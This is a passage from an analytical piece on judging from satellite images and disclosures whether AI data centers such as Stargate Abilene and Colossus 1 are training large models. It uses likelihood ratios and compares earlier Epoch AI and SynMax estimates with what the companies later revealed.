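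A decisive run at an unremarkable site would cause the opposite error. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In late May, Microsoft's president disclosed that the company had built a data center in Iowa exclusively for OpenAI to train the model, Fortune (2023) reported. Lee estimates that Fairwater Atlanta could do about 70 runs of that size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took, so the Iowa cluster needed only about one-seventieth of Fairwater Atlanta's capacity.

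An observer using the example's method would dismiss a small site with several tenants and an ordinary layout. If the features are treated as independent, the same illustrative percentages give ratios of 0.14 for size, 0.5 for tenants and 0.75 for layout. Together, these reduce a starting probability of 10% to about 0.6%. That estimate is sensible for any one site, but among 500 such sites, three on average would still have a large training job, and the observer would probably not be watching any of them.

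Even a correct judgment becomes outdated. Suppose that each month there is a one-in-three chance that the operator gives a site new work, and a 10% chance that the new work is a large training job. After t months without new evidence, an initial 98.5% becomes

0.10 + (0.985 − 0.10) × (2/3)ᵗ

or 69% after one month, 36% after three and 18% after six. These rates are invented, but a site's use can change quickly, as it did at Colossus 1, so a judgment about current use should have a date and an expiry date. Estimates of a building's cooling capacity last much longer.

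### Comparing past estimates with later disclosures

The best way to test such judgments is to compare them with what the company later reveals. At Stargate Abilene, the outside estimate was too high. From a satellite image taken on March 24, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four of the site's eight buildings were operating. On April 22, Oracle stated that 200 MW was operational, which is enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI now lists two as operating in March. The other two had looked complete in the image, though fewer cars were parked beside them.

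Epoch AI was more cautious about the next two buildings. It did not count them as operating in late July, and instead counts both from September 10, when Oracle announced their delivery, although they could have been ready earlier. It assumed that the last two would take as long to finish as an earlier building and estimated that they started on November 1, so a quarter of the site's listed 824 MW still depends on a forecast.

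OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, published on April 29, 2026, says that the company trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. Only about a quarter of the site's planned capacity was operating on that date. An observer who knew the site's size and tenant would have had good reason to suspect training there, but the announcement doesn't give the date of the run or how much of the site the run used.

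Epoch AI's figure of 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 was close to the "over 220,000" that Anthropic later announced. The match is weak evidence that outside observation is accurate, because Epoch AI's figure came partly from numbers Musk had already posted.

The largest check concerns opening dates. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* reviews the company's own forecasts, which it makes from weekly satellite images and sells to customers. The review covers 168 projects that, as of September 8, 2025, were due to open by the end of June 2026. Of their combined 11 GW of capacity, only 5.5 GW opened on time. For 12 of the projects, totaling 2.2 GW, the reported opening date was earlier than SynMax considered physically possible. Eleven of these missed their dates, and the one that opened on time was a 30 MW facility.

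These figures are enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. SynMax's warnings covered about 2.17 GW of the 5.5 GW that was late (39%) and 0.03 GW of the 5.5 GW that was on time (0.5%), so the likelihood ratio of a warning as evidence of delay was about 72. Counting projects instead of gigawatts would give a ratio of about 11, if roughly half of the projects were late. The difference is large because both ratios depend on a single exception, but even the lower one makes satellite images strong evidence that an announced date is unrealistic.

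None of these comparisons tests a probability that a site was training. Such a test would require many dated forecasts and later disclosures. Of 20 sites with the outward features in the example, about 8 should turn out to have had a large training job if 40% was right, and about 14 if 71% was right. Chance would typically change either number by about 2, so 20 disclosures would usually be enough to tell which estimate was better.

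Companies' voluntary announcements are unlikely to provide a fair sample of sites. A developer may announce where it trained a successful model, but it has little reason to announce that another site did no training that month. A likelihood ratio requires estimates of how often a feature, such as large size or a single tenant, occurs at training sites and how often it occurs at other sites. Announcements can help with only the first estimate.
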